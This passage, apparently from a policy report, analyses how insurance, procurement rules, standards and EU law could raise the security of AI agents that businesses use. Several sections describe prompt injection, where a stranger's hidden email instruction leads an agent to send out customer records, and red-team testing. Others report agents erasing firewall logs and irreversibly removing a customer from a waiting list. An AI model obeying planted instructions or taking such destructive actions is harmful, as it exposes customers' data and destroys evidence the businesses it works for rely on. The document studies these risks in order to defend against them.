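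Neither measurement isolates the effect of insurance. An insurer can achieve a low loss ratio by charging more or by turning away risky firms, but neither makes firms safer unless they improve to get cover. The German firms that bought insurance may have been more careful to begin with. A US study of car insurance, which Trout cites, handled this problem better. Safer drivers were more likely to let their insurer monitor them, but they also became 30% safer once monitored. That is good evidence that monitoring can work, though how well a firm has secured its agents is harder to measure than how hard a driver brakes.

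Trout also defends insurers' pricing. He attributes the losses of 2020 and 2021 largely to the pandemic and notes that loss ratios later returned to normal. This suggests that insurers can predict their total claims fairly well, but he accepts that it is little evidence that they charge each customer according to its security, which is what gives a firm a reason to improve.

Cyber insurance may also cover too little to have much effect in either direction. Trout and colleagues report that it pays only 28% of an insured business's losses in the average breach. If insurance covered 28% of the example company's loss at a flat premium, the company would spend about $239,000 on security instead of $300,000, and the total expected cost would rise by only about $11,000.

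### When do insurers prevent more harm than they encourage?

Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. An insurer can't improve the precautions of a firm that already takes the right amount of care, but it can help when a firm couldn't pay for the harm it causes, when competitors pressure the firm to rush, or when its managers underestimate rare disasters.

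Whether insurers use that opportunity depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the market. Trout applies the framework to developers of the most advanced AI models, and the last column of the table extends it to businesses that use agents.

| Factor | Insurers prevent more when | Businesses that use agents |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | It is large enough to be worth inspecting closely | Favourable for a bank, unfavourable for a small shop |
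| Risk | Losses are rare and severe, and liability is clear | Mixed, because many losses are small and the law is unsettled |
| Insurer | It specialises in one industry, or its customers own it | A few specialists exist, but general insurers carry most of the risk |
| Market | The insurer keeps the benefit of its own safety work | Unfavourable, because rival insurers can copy a useful discovery |

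The effect of insurance on safety depends on the type of risk. In the studies that Trout cites, insurance tended to reduce catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but had a weak effect on routine pollution or even made it worse. Nuclear insurers, which cover a few large customers against severe accidents, employ engineers, inspect power stations and adjust premiums to what they find. By contrast, research on insurance against employees' lawsuits found that insurers mostly coached employers to avoid being sued, and did less to improve the workplace.

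Criminals make the insurer's job harder by adapting to whatever defences insurers require, and they may demand a larger ransom from a victim they know is insured. In the 2026 article, Trout expects AI risk to involve less of this criminal behaviour than cyber risk does. That is plausible for an agent that deletes a database by mistake, but prompt injection always involves an attacker. Insurers may therefore do more to prevent agents' mistakes than to prevent hijacking.

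### Which losses will a policy pay for?

Many firms already have insurance that might cover losses from their agents, although neither they nor their insurers planned it. This is called silent cover, meaning cover for AI losses under a policy that neither mentions nor prices them. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that silent cover accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents in March 2026.

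Under silent cover, the insurer hasn't asked about the agent, so the firm pays the same premium however badly it secures the agent. The firm also can't be sure that the insurer will pay a claim. Insurers may not realise how much risk they have taken on. In one survey of members of the Lloyd's insurance market, nearly half thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. But in a separate Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

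Some insurers are responding by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has produced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance, the policy that covers a business when it injures someone or damages their property. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes what each removes when the harm arises from generative AI:

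| Exclusion | What the policy stops covering |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage caused by the firm's products or completed work |

Verisk's definition of generative AI includes any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, so it covers agents as well as chatbots. More insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions, but a lawyer told Jergler that nobody would know how widely they apply until policies come up for renewal.

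An exclusion can improve security compared with full cover at a flat premium. It moves a solvent company from the second row of the first table to the top row, where the company bears the whole loss and spends $300,000. But victims may get nothing if the company can't pay.

Most cyber insurers, by contrast, are clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI rather than excluding it, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report from August. QBE, for instance, still covers a conventional cyber incident even if AI helped to cause it. Some in the industry are discussing narrower exclusions for failures that hit many firms at once and for costly decisions by an agent that was working as designed.

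The hardest claims involve no attacker and no unauthorised access, because most cyber policies assume a security event such as a stolen password or an attack on a server. For example, a company might let an agent into its network to fix weaknesses, and the agent might exploit one of them and expose sensitive data. Karthik Ramakrishnan, whose company Armilla AI sells specialist AI cover, told Reuters that such cases are harder to fit into existing policies. The difficulty is real, although he benefits if firms think they need a separate policy.

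Prompt injection can raise the same question even though there is an attacker. The thief in the furniture example sent an email but never logged in to the shop's systems, and the agent used access that the shop had given it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses prompt injection to illustrate how a claim can depend on whether the policy's wording treats such an attack as unauthorised access.

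One study used public documents to compare 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently judged whether each product covered each threat, excluded it or left it unclear. The study found that specialist insurers concentrate on different problems, with Munich Re emphasising models whose performance declines, Armilla false outputs, and Coalition deepfakes. It counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, so it treats its results as an upper limit on the cover that firms can rely on.

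According to Trout and colleagues, specialist policies are expensive, often narrow, and currently pay at most $50 million. That limit would be ample for the furniture shop, but the largest companies would want ten to a hundred times as much.

Leung and colleagues recommend that firms put security controls on some agents before insurers cover them. Insurance is meant for losses that happen by chance, and they regard an agent as exploitable by design if it can access private data, read text from strangers and send information out (Willison's "lethal trifecta"). An insurer could refuse to cover such an agent until the firm removed one of these abilities. Checking that the firm had done so would be easier than checking a general promise to take reasonable care, and the requirement would address prompt injection directly.

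### Can insurers measure an agent's security?

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout and colleagues propose using tests of the agent itself to set premiums, because past claims are scarce and soon go out of date. In simplified form, their formula is:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin)

To estimate its expected annual payout, an insurer multiplies severity (the cost of an incident), probability (the chance of one each time the agent does a task) and exposure (the number of tasks a year). It then adjusts for the system's design, the industry and the risk of many claims at once. Suppose an agent handles a million emails a year, and one email in ten million leads to a breach costing $4 million. The insurer expects to pay $400,000 a year. If it adds 20% for the risk of simultaneous claims and keeps 20% of the premium as profit, it charges $600,000.

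They suggest two kinds of test. Performance evaluations measure how often the agent fails in the conditions it will normally face. In red teaming, testers attack the agent to find out how much damage a successful attacker could do. A firm that narrows its agent's permissions should do better in red teaming even if attackers can trick the agent as often as before.

These tests can estimate how often an agent obeys a hidden instruction, but not how many of its emails will contain one, which depends on criminals. They therefore give an insurer only part of the probability it needs. An insurer could still use them to compare agents that do the same job, which is enough to justify a discount. The tests would have to be varied and frequent, since the ranking of Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 reversed in Anthropic's published results when a stronger automated attacker tested them.

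Insurers could also get data from model providers. A provider can often see which model a firm uses, which tools the firm's agent calls and whether the firm has switched off the provider's filters. With the firm's consent, an insurer could use these records to notice when the firm expands its agent's powers partway through the year. This would also reduce the difficulty with warranties, because the insurer could see more of what the firm had done.

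AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, covers the security, safety and reliability of agents that businesses use. To earn a certificate, an agent must reach set scores in tests that outsiders repeat every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. Trout and colleagues compare it with three other AI standards and frameworks and find that only AIUC-1 requires particular test scores. They also find it more rigid and burdensome than the others, and somewhat hard to keep up with because it changes so often. AIUC-1 sets no requirements for the companies that supply the underlying model or cloud computing.

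The report discloses that three of its authors, including Trout, work for AIUC. The other authors checked the comparison but took no position on whether AIUC-1 is better. The best evidence for the standard would be fewer claims from certified agents than from similar uncertified ones, but the market is too young to have much claims data.

An insurer that certifies agents has more reason to be strict than a company that only sells certificates, as TRUSTe did, because the insurer pays claims when an agent it certified proves insecure. That incentive is weaker if one company sells the certificates and another pays the claims. A buyer should therefore ask who would lose money if the certificate were wrong.

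Insurers have tested new technology before. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment for fire hazards, and its mark became a common condition for insurance. Agents are harder to certify than electrical equipment because they change after the test and criminals look for ways around whatever the test covered.

The report also recommends that insurers pool data on incidents and near misses. In the United States, malpractice insurers and anaesthetists studied claims together to find out what was harming patients. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, although better equipment and drugs may also have helped.

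Insurers often prefer to keep their data private because it helps them set better prices than their rivals. Major cyber insurers didn't form a data-sharing partnership until 2021. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers gain less from hoarding data about agents because it goes out of date within months. But that also makes the data less useful to share, unless insurers can collect and analyse it much faster than they do now. Trout and colleagues also support mandatory reporting of severe incidents.

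### What if thousands of firms claim at once?

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million. If the losses are independent, the chance of paying more than $20 million is below 0.2%.

Now suppose that all the losses would come from one flaw in a model that every firm uses, and that the flaw has a 1% chance of causing them each year. The insurer still pays $10 million a year on average, but in a bad year it owes $1 billion. It needs access to fifty times as much money as before, and has to charge customers for keeping that money available.

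Agents are prone to this accumulation risk because most depend on three model providers. Trout and colleagues add other sources, such as shared cloud services, a weakness in a common protocol like MCP, and a court ruling that makes many firms liable at once.

Accumulation risk also weakens the reward for good security. If most of a firm's premium covers the risk that a provider fails, narrowing its own agent's permissions can lower only the rest.

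Insurers currently protect themselves with low coverage limits and by excluding large failures at model providers. Those exclusions are hard to apply when both the model and the firm using it are at fault. If a stranger's email gets the furniture shop's agent to send out customer records, the model has failed by following its instructions, and the shop has failed by giving the agent every customer's record. To work out which failure mattered more, an insurer might have to test the same email on the model without the shop's software. If the insurer blamed the model, an exclusion for providers' failures could remove much of the cover for prompt injection.

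Trout reports that the NotPetya attack of 2017 caused $3 billion of insured losses without destabilising the market. US cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year. But they had reduced their exposure to catastrophes through exclusions and low coverage limits, so their survival doesn't show that they could afford to cover such losses in full.

Some disasters would be too large for insurers to cover, however well they priced the risk. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for AI catastrophes costing more than $50 billion, and think governments would have to provide most of that cover.

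### Should the law require firms to buy insurance?

The case for compulsory insurance is strongest for judgment-proof firms, such as the start-up with only $250,000 to cover a $4 million liability. It has no reason to buy insurance voluntarily, since most of the benefit would go to its victims.

Suppose the law requires the start-up to buy full cover, and the premium depends on its precautions. Its cheapest option is to spend $300,000 on security and $400,000 on the premium. The start-up will then use the agent only if the agent is worth more than $700,000 to it. That is the right choice for society as long as nobody else benefits from the agent.

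If the premium doesn't depend on precautions, cover would cost the start-up $1.6 million, and it would still spend nothing on security. It would have to give up an agent worth $1 million, even though the agent would be worth using with proper security. Larger firms could also become less careful. The company with $2 million at stake would spend $183,000 on security without insurance, but nothing with full cover at a flat premium. A deductible wouldn't make the start-up more careful, because the firm could pay at most $250,000 of it, which is too little to make any precaution worthwhile.

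Trout points out that even crude premiums rise with the size of a firm's operations, so they discourage firms from taking on too much risky activity. But a premium that doesn't depend on how carefully a firm uses its agents discourages careful use as much as careless use.

Some evidence suggests that compulsory insurance works. Trout cites research by Judson Boomhower on oil and gas drilling, where requiring insurance improved environmental outcomes. But Trout doesn't recommend requiring every business that uses agents to buy insurance. He argues that a broad requirement with coverage limits of around $100 million would do little good, because insurers would compete for customers, wait for claims data, exclude catastrophes if they could, and have little reason to inspect thousands of small policyholders.

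He prefers a narrow requirement for the few developers of the most advanced models. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. They couldn't use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because it wouldn't provide an independent check.

Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell that much cover. Based on conversations with people in the industry, Trout expects them to charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and expects cover to become unavailable somewhere above $500 million. He therefore wants AI developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, as nuclear power companies did. If the developers refused, the government could make insurers cover them through a joint pool.

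A mutual would give each developer a financial interest in its rivals' safety and let them share the cost of research. Trout also notes that insurers have priced rare disasters before with very little data. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report of the time estimated one per 20,000 years. But reactors change much more slowly than AI models, so insurers had longer to understand them.

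Schwarcz and Wolff are more pessimistic because they doubt that insurers can assess most AI systems or know which safeguards to require. They would rather start with laws requiring companies to report risks and incidents. Compulsory insurance could also give insurers a reason to lobby against wider liability, since they would have to pay the resulting claims. Trout replies that a study of earlier changes to US liability law found little evidence that insurers had much influence on them.

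The two sides disagree less about ordinary businesses than about the largest AI developers. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can price a customer's precautions, and Trout expects little from a broad insurance requirement. Until insurers can measure how well small firms secure their agents, requiring all of them to buy insurance would mainly help compensate victims. Lawmakers who want a requirement could start with firms whose agents could cause more harm than the firms could pay for. They could also require insurers to make cover depend on a few controls that insurers can check, such as narrow permissions and a working log.

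## Can procurement rules and mandatory standards raise security?

An insurer can refuse to cover an agent that lacks narrow permissions or a working log, but a firm that doesn't want insurance can ignore the insurer. Large customers and governments have more power over vendors, because a customer can refuse to buy an agent that lacks certain controls and a government can ban its sale.

Moore's example of the computers that run power grids, pipelines and water plants shows why someone might need to use that power. Their makers never designed them to be connected to the internet, yet a researcher found thousands that anyone could reach. Operators connect them because remote maintenance is cheap, known attacks have been rare, and the public would share the cost of a failure. Customers can't tell which operators are secure, and governments usually don't control the equipment, so the decision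 is left to the operators, who choose convenience. A firm that gives its agent broad access to save staff time makes a similar choice.

### How one large customer can change a product

Suppose a vendor sells an agent with broad permissions and poor logs. A government department offers a contract worth $400,000 in profit if the vendor fixes both, which would cost $250,000. The vendor can then sell the improved agent to everyone, which would add $30,000 in customer support costs, or keep a separate government version, which would cost $100,000. Selling it to everyone costs less, so the vendor does that, and customers who never asked for better security also get it.

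But if other customers dislike the narrower permissions enough to cost the vendor $200,000 of profit, it will keep two versions, and only the department will be safer.

A small customer has no such influence. The vendor would turn down a contract worth $50,000 in profit rather than spend $280,000 to win it. But six small customers that all wanted the same controls would together bring in $300,000 in profit, enough to justify the expense. A shared standard can therefore give small buyers some of the power of a large one, as long as they don't each add their own requirements.

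One customer's demands can help others, as happened with Microsoft's logs. In 2023, Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's email service and read US officials' mail. The State Department noticed because it paid extra for detailed logs. After talks with CISA, Microsoft agreed to give customers worldwide more of these logs at no extra charge.

Governments can also make private buyers more demanding. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which since January 2025 has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage the risks from their technology suppliers. These firms must write many of the requirements into their supplier contracts, so a developer selling agents to banks has to meet those too.

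### What a legal minimum adds

A legal minimum also binds vendors that don't depend on any one customer. In the earlier licence example, an insecure agent worth $120 to buyers drove out a secure one worth $200, because buyers couldn't tell them apart. If a regulator kept the insecure agent off the market, buyers would know that every agent on sale was secure. The gain per licence would rise from $20 to $35, and no vendor could undercut a careful rival by skipping the security work.

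However, a uniform minimum hurts buyers who need little security. A firm whose agent only sorts meeting notes might value the insecure agent at $120 and the secure one at $130. Since the secure agent costs $165 to supply, the firm would go without, and the $20 gain from the insecure agent would disappear. If more than about 43% of buyers were like this firm, and their agents harmed nobody else, the minimum would do more harm than good. It makes more sense to set stricter rules for agents that hold other people's data or control money.

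### When the vendor pays the inspector

Since the 1990s, governments have used an international scheme called Common Criteria to evaluate the security of products such as operating systems and smartcards. The vendor chooses a licensed laboratory and pays for the evaluation. Anderson warned in his 2001 paper that vendors would look for the most lenient laboratory. Laboratories lose business by being strict, and they rarely face consequences for the flaws they miss.

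A certificate also covers only one version in one configuration. Windows 2000 was certified in 2002 and needed security patches for years afterward. An agent's certificate would go out of date even faster. The evaluation may still have made Windows more secure than it would otherwise have been, but in 2006 the US Government Accountability Office found that the American part of the scheme lacked the performance measures needed to show how well it worked.

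FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, reduces some of these problems. Vendors still generally pay their assessors, but government officials review the results, and vendors must keep reporting on their security after approval. Many agencies can rely on the same approval, which combines their buying power.

The benefits don't always reach other customers. Amazon and Microsoft both run separate clouds for government, as the vendor in the example did when its other customers disliked the controls. Approved services can still be breached. Hackers broke into an approved Microsoft email service in 2023, though one breach is weak evidence against a programme that covers hundreds of services. A better test would compare breaches at approved and similar unapproved services.

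### Card payments and Cyber Essentials

The card companies' security standard, PCI DSS, applies through contracts rather than law. The US retailer Target passed an assessment in September 2013. Within weeks, thieves used a contractor's stolen password to enter its network, and they then took the details of about 40 million cards. Card companies have often responded to such breaches by saying that the firm was found not to be following the standard at the time. That may be true, but an investigator who searches a large company after a breach will nearly always find some lapse, so the response means little unless similar firms that avoided a breach had fewer lapses.

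A better model for agents is the standard's rule that shops must not keep a card's three-digit security code after the bank has approved a payment. An assessor can check this by searching the shop's databases, and a thief who breaks into them won't find any codes to steal. Narrow permissions limit the damage from a hijacked agent in the same way.

Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme that certifies organisations that have five basic controls in place: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, limits on user access and protection against malicious software. Some government contracts have required it since 2014. Applicants for the basic certificate answer questions about their own systems, while the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, includes hands-on tests.

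The government says organisations with the controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. But the controls probably don't account for all of this difference, because organisations that seek a certificate may already be more careful.

| How often certified organisations would have claimed without the scheme, compared with others | Reduction in claims due to the scheme |
|---|---|
| Equally often | 92% |
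| A third as often | 76% |
| A tenth as often | 20% |

Insurance could add to the selection effect. Small UK organisations can receive cyber cover automatically with their certificate, but other firms have to seek it out and may do so because they expect trouble. A firm that got its cover automatically may also forget that it can claim.

The controls probably help, because selection alone would have to be very strong to explain a 92% gap. Comparing claims from the same firms before and after certification would provide better evidence. The best evidence would come from firms that got certified only because a government contract required it, since they didn't choose the scheme out of caution.

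### The rise and fall of the US software attestation

In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a software supplier to many US agencies. President Biden responded in May 2021 with an executive order that used the government's buying power to demand safer software. Vendors would have to sign a form attesting that they followed certain practices recommended by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The government introduced the standard attestation process in 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026).

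Vendors could usually sign the form without an outside inspection, so its value depended on the penalty for lying. Under the False Claims Act, a company that defrauds the US government can owe three times the government's loss. If a dishonest vendor gains as much as the government loses and faces no other fines, triple damages deter it only when its chance of getting caught exceeds one in three, which is high for a false statement about how a company writes its code.

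The White House budget office withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. In the memo *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), the office's director called the process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Each agency must now keep an inventory of its software and hardware and set its own policy to suit its risks. Agencies may still use the form, and may write contracts that require a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components. The memo sets no requirements specific to AI agents.

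The change was not a complete surprise, because the administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into the federal purchasing rules (Crowell & Moring, *Software De-Simplified*, 2026).

Vought was right that the process was unproven, but it had run across the government for less than two years. His complaint about the burden is more doubtful. Steve Lipner directs SAFECode, a software industry group that had its own concerns about the form, but he wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that it wasn't especially burdensome. He thought its main weakness was that it covered only some of NIST's practices. A company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet all of them. Companies without such a programme would have found the form harder, but a useful requirement should be harder for careless vendors.

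Letting each agency decide means it could demand strict controls on an AI agent that pays benefits and fewer on one that summarises public reports. The general form asked how a vendor developed its software and didn't cover the permissions an agent should have. However, if each agency asks for something different, they lose the influence of a shared standard. Morrison Foerster also expects the "ad hoc approach" to create more uncertainty for vendors.

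### Does the EU's Cyber Resilience Act cover agents?

Europe has moved in the opposite direction with the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets a legal minimum for software and devices that connect to a network. The reporting duties that began in September 2026 cover products already on the market, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). After the first warning, a manufacturer has to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on a severe incident is due within a month, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). For a flaw that attackers are exploiting, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The main security duties start on 11 December 2027.

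In April 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law* concluded that, of the EU's product laws, this one most naturally covers agents. Guidance that the European Commission adopted on 27 July suggests a large gap. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that software is covered when a user can download, install or otherwise run it on their own side, but that software running remotely for the user regularly falls outside the Act. The guidance isn't binding, and a court could disagree. Applied to agents, it would probably work as follows:

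| Agent | Probably covered? |
|---|---|
| A coding agent that customers install on their own computers | Yes |
| A phone assistant that depends on its maker's own servers | Yes, including the part on the servers |
| A customer-service agent that runs on the vendor's servers and opens in a browser | No |
| An agent that a company builds only for its own staff | No |

The third row matters most because it could include the furniture shop's agent. Two agents with the same abilities could face different rules depending on where they run, and a developer could avoid the Act by moving an installed agent to its own servers. The developer might still have duties under other laws. The EU AI Act, for example, sets cyber security requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as an agent that screens job applicants. But a customer-service agent usually isn't high-risk, and an amendment has postponed those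 requirements until at least December 2027.

Where the Cyber Resilience Act does apply, products must have secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale (text reproduced in Danish Standards, *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions*, 2025). Read strictly, the second requirement could ban almost every agent, because prompt injection is a known weakness.

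However, the requirement depends on a risk assessment, and Orrick notes that some risk may remain if the manufacturer has dealt with it sufficiently. If the available precautions aren't enough, the manufacturer may have to change what the product does. For instance, the developer of an email assistant might have to stop it from writing to strangers.

Manufacturers can't justify a risk by their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. The company in the customer-mail example could not defend spending only $100,000 by arguing that more security wouldn't pay for itself. This restriction addresses under-investment directly. But ignoring cost completely would be a mistake, since spending $900,000 in that example left everyone worse off than spending $100,000. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of security, which lets regulators avoid that outcome.

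Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, most manufacturers will certify their own products. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* explains that stricter rules apply to listed categories such as browsers and password managers. A browser's maker has to follow a recognised standard or certification scheme, or else get an outside assessment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that the European standards body ETSI left browsers with built-in agents out of its planned browser standard, so their makers may need an outside assessment. An installed agent that pays invoices could do more harm than these browsers, but it may not fit any listed category, in which case its developer could certify it without an outside assessment.

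Rules can also become outdated. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) argues that AI agents that find and exploit flaws undermine the assumptions behind the Act. Manufacturers could handle many newly discovered flaws by documenting which ones they fix first, but a certificate would soon overstate the product's security. This is a strong objection to one-time certification, but a weaker one to the Act's continuing duties. Manufacturers generally have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, and Orrick notes that they can't just repeat the same tests when new threats appear.

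### Which controls can a rule require today?

A requirement is useful when a buyer or inspector can check compliance without trusting the vendor's description. The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published in May 2026 is voluntary, but several of its recommendations could become requirements of this kind.

| Control | Possible requirement | How to check it | What can still go wrong |
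|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | An agent that summarises email can read messages but not send or delete them | Try to send and delete messages through the agent's account | The agent misuses access it needs |
| Separate identity | Each agent has its own account and keys, which the owner can cancel | Look for shared keys, then cancel one and see whether access stops | An attacker steals a valid key |
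| Logging | The log records every action, and the agent can't change it | Run known tasks, compare them with the log, then try to alter it | Nobody reads the log |
| Human approval | The system blocks payments and deletions until a person approves | Try to make a payment without approval | The person approves without looking |

These controls have to work outside the model. To prevent an agent from deleting files, the software that connects it to them has to make deletion impossible. *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that telling a model not to delete files isn't a security control, because a hidden instruction may cause it to delete them anyway.

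The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to almost any file. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, erasing evidence that investigators might need. A buyer could have found this weakness before deployment by trying to delete a log through the agent's account. The agencies recommend that a person review any request to delete logs, and that the system's designers, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

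Rules that require approval for irreversible actions are hard to specify. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the Australian gym user's agent removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. A rule that listed payments and deletions might not have covered that change. It would be safer to list the few actions an agent may take alone and require approval for everything else, although that would make the agent less useful.

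Rules can't yet set a pass-or-fail requirement for resistance to prompt injection, such as a maximum attack success rate, because the same model can score anywhere from 0% to 57% depending on the test and the safeguards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say input controls can only "partially mitigate" many common risks, and that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation "nearly impossible". A rule could still require vendors to run a common test and publish the result, as long as buyers didn't treat a good score as proof of safety. Like an insurer, a buyer could also refuse any agent that combines all three abilities in Willison's "lethal trifecta".

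### What NIST could settle

NIST may eventually give US buyers a shared set of requirements. It asked for comments on agent security in January 2026 and started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*. Managing agents' identities was one of its six priorities. NIST's standards are mostly voluntary, but a buyer can make one binding by putting it in a contract.

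In one response, the International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank, argues that legal uncertainty discourages firms from keeping the logs they need. A hospital might want a full record of its claims agent's actions to detect prompt injection, but those records could contain patients' medical data. If the hospital keeps fewer records to avoid breaking privacy law, it could miss an attack. US regulators have penalised one company for using AI surveillance without reasonable safeguards and ordered another to delete data it no longer needed.

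ICLE expects small firms to cut back on monitoring the most, because they can't easily afford legal advice. This prediction comes from economic theory, not from data on how many firms have stopped logging. It still suggests that NIST could usefully define which records security requires, who may see them and how long to keep them. A buyer could then demand a log without asking the vendor to record everything.

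### Cost, new entrants and false assurance

Compliance costs can outweigh the benefit of a rule. In the customer-mail example, raising the company's security spending from $100,000 to $300,000 saves the company and outsiders a combined net $200,000. Paperwork that cost more than this would wipe out the gain. If both the company and outsiders had only a tenth as much to lose, the ideal spending would fall to about $26,000, and moving there from the company's own choice of zero would save only about $7,000. Even modest paperwork could then cost more than the rule saves. Exemptions should therefore depend on how much harm an agent could do, not just on the size of the firm, because a small firm can hold a large database.

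Rules with high fixed costs can also keep new competitors out. ICLE cites research finding that the GDPR caused about a third of apps on Google Play to leave the market. Some of those apps may have had few users or handled data badly, so we can't tell from the number alone how much users lost. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that small developers can absorb any burden. Free test software and a single certificate that many buyers accept would lower the cost of compliance. The certificate could even help a careful start-up by giving customers who don't know it a reason to trust it.

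False assurance is harder to prevent. Suppose certification halves the chance that an attacker hijacks an agent, but a reassured customer gives the agent access to three times as many records. If the loss from a hijacking grows in proportion to the number of records, the expected loss rises by half. ICLE observes that organisations in Singapore can still have gaps in monitoring after formally adopting security standards.

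A certificate would be less misleading if it named the model version, tools and permissions that the inspector tested. If the vendor later let the agent send email or approve refunds, the certificate would lapse until someone retested the agent.
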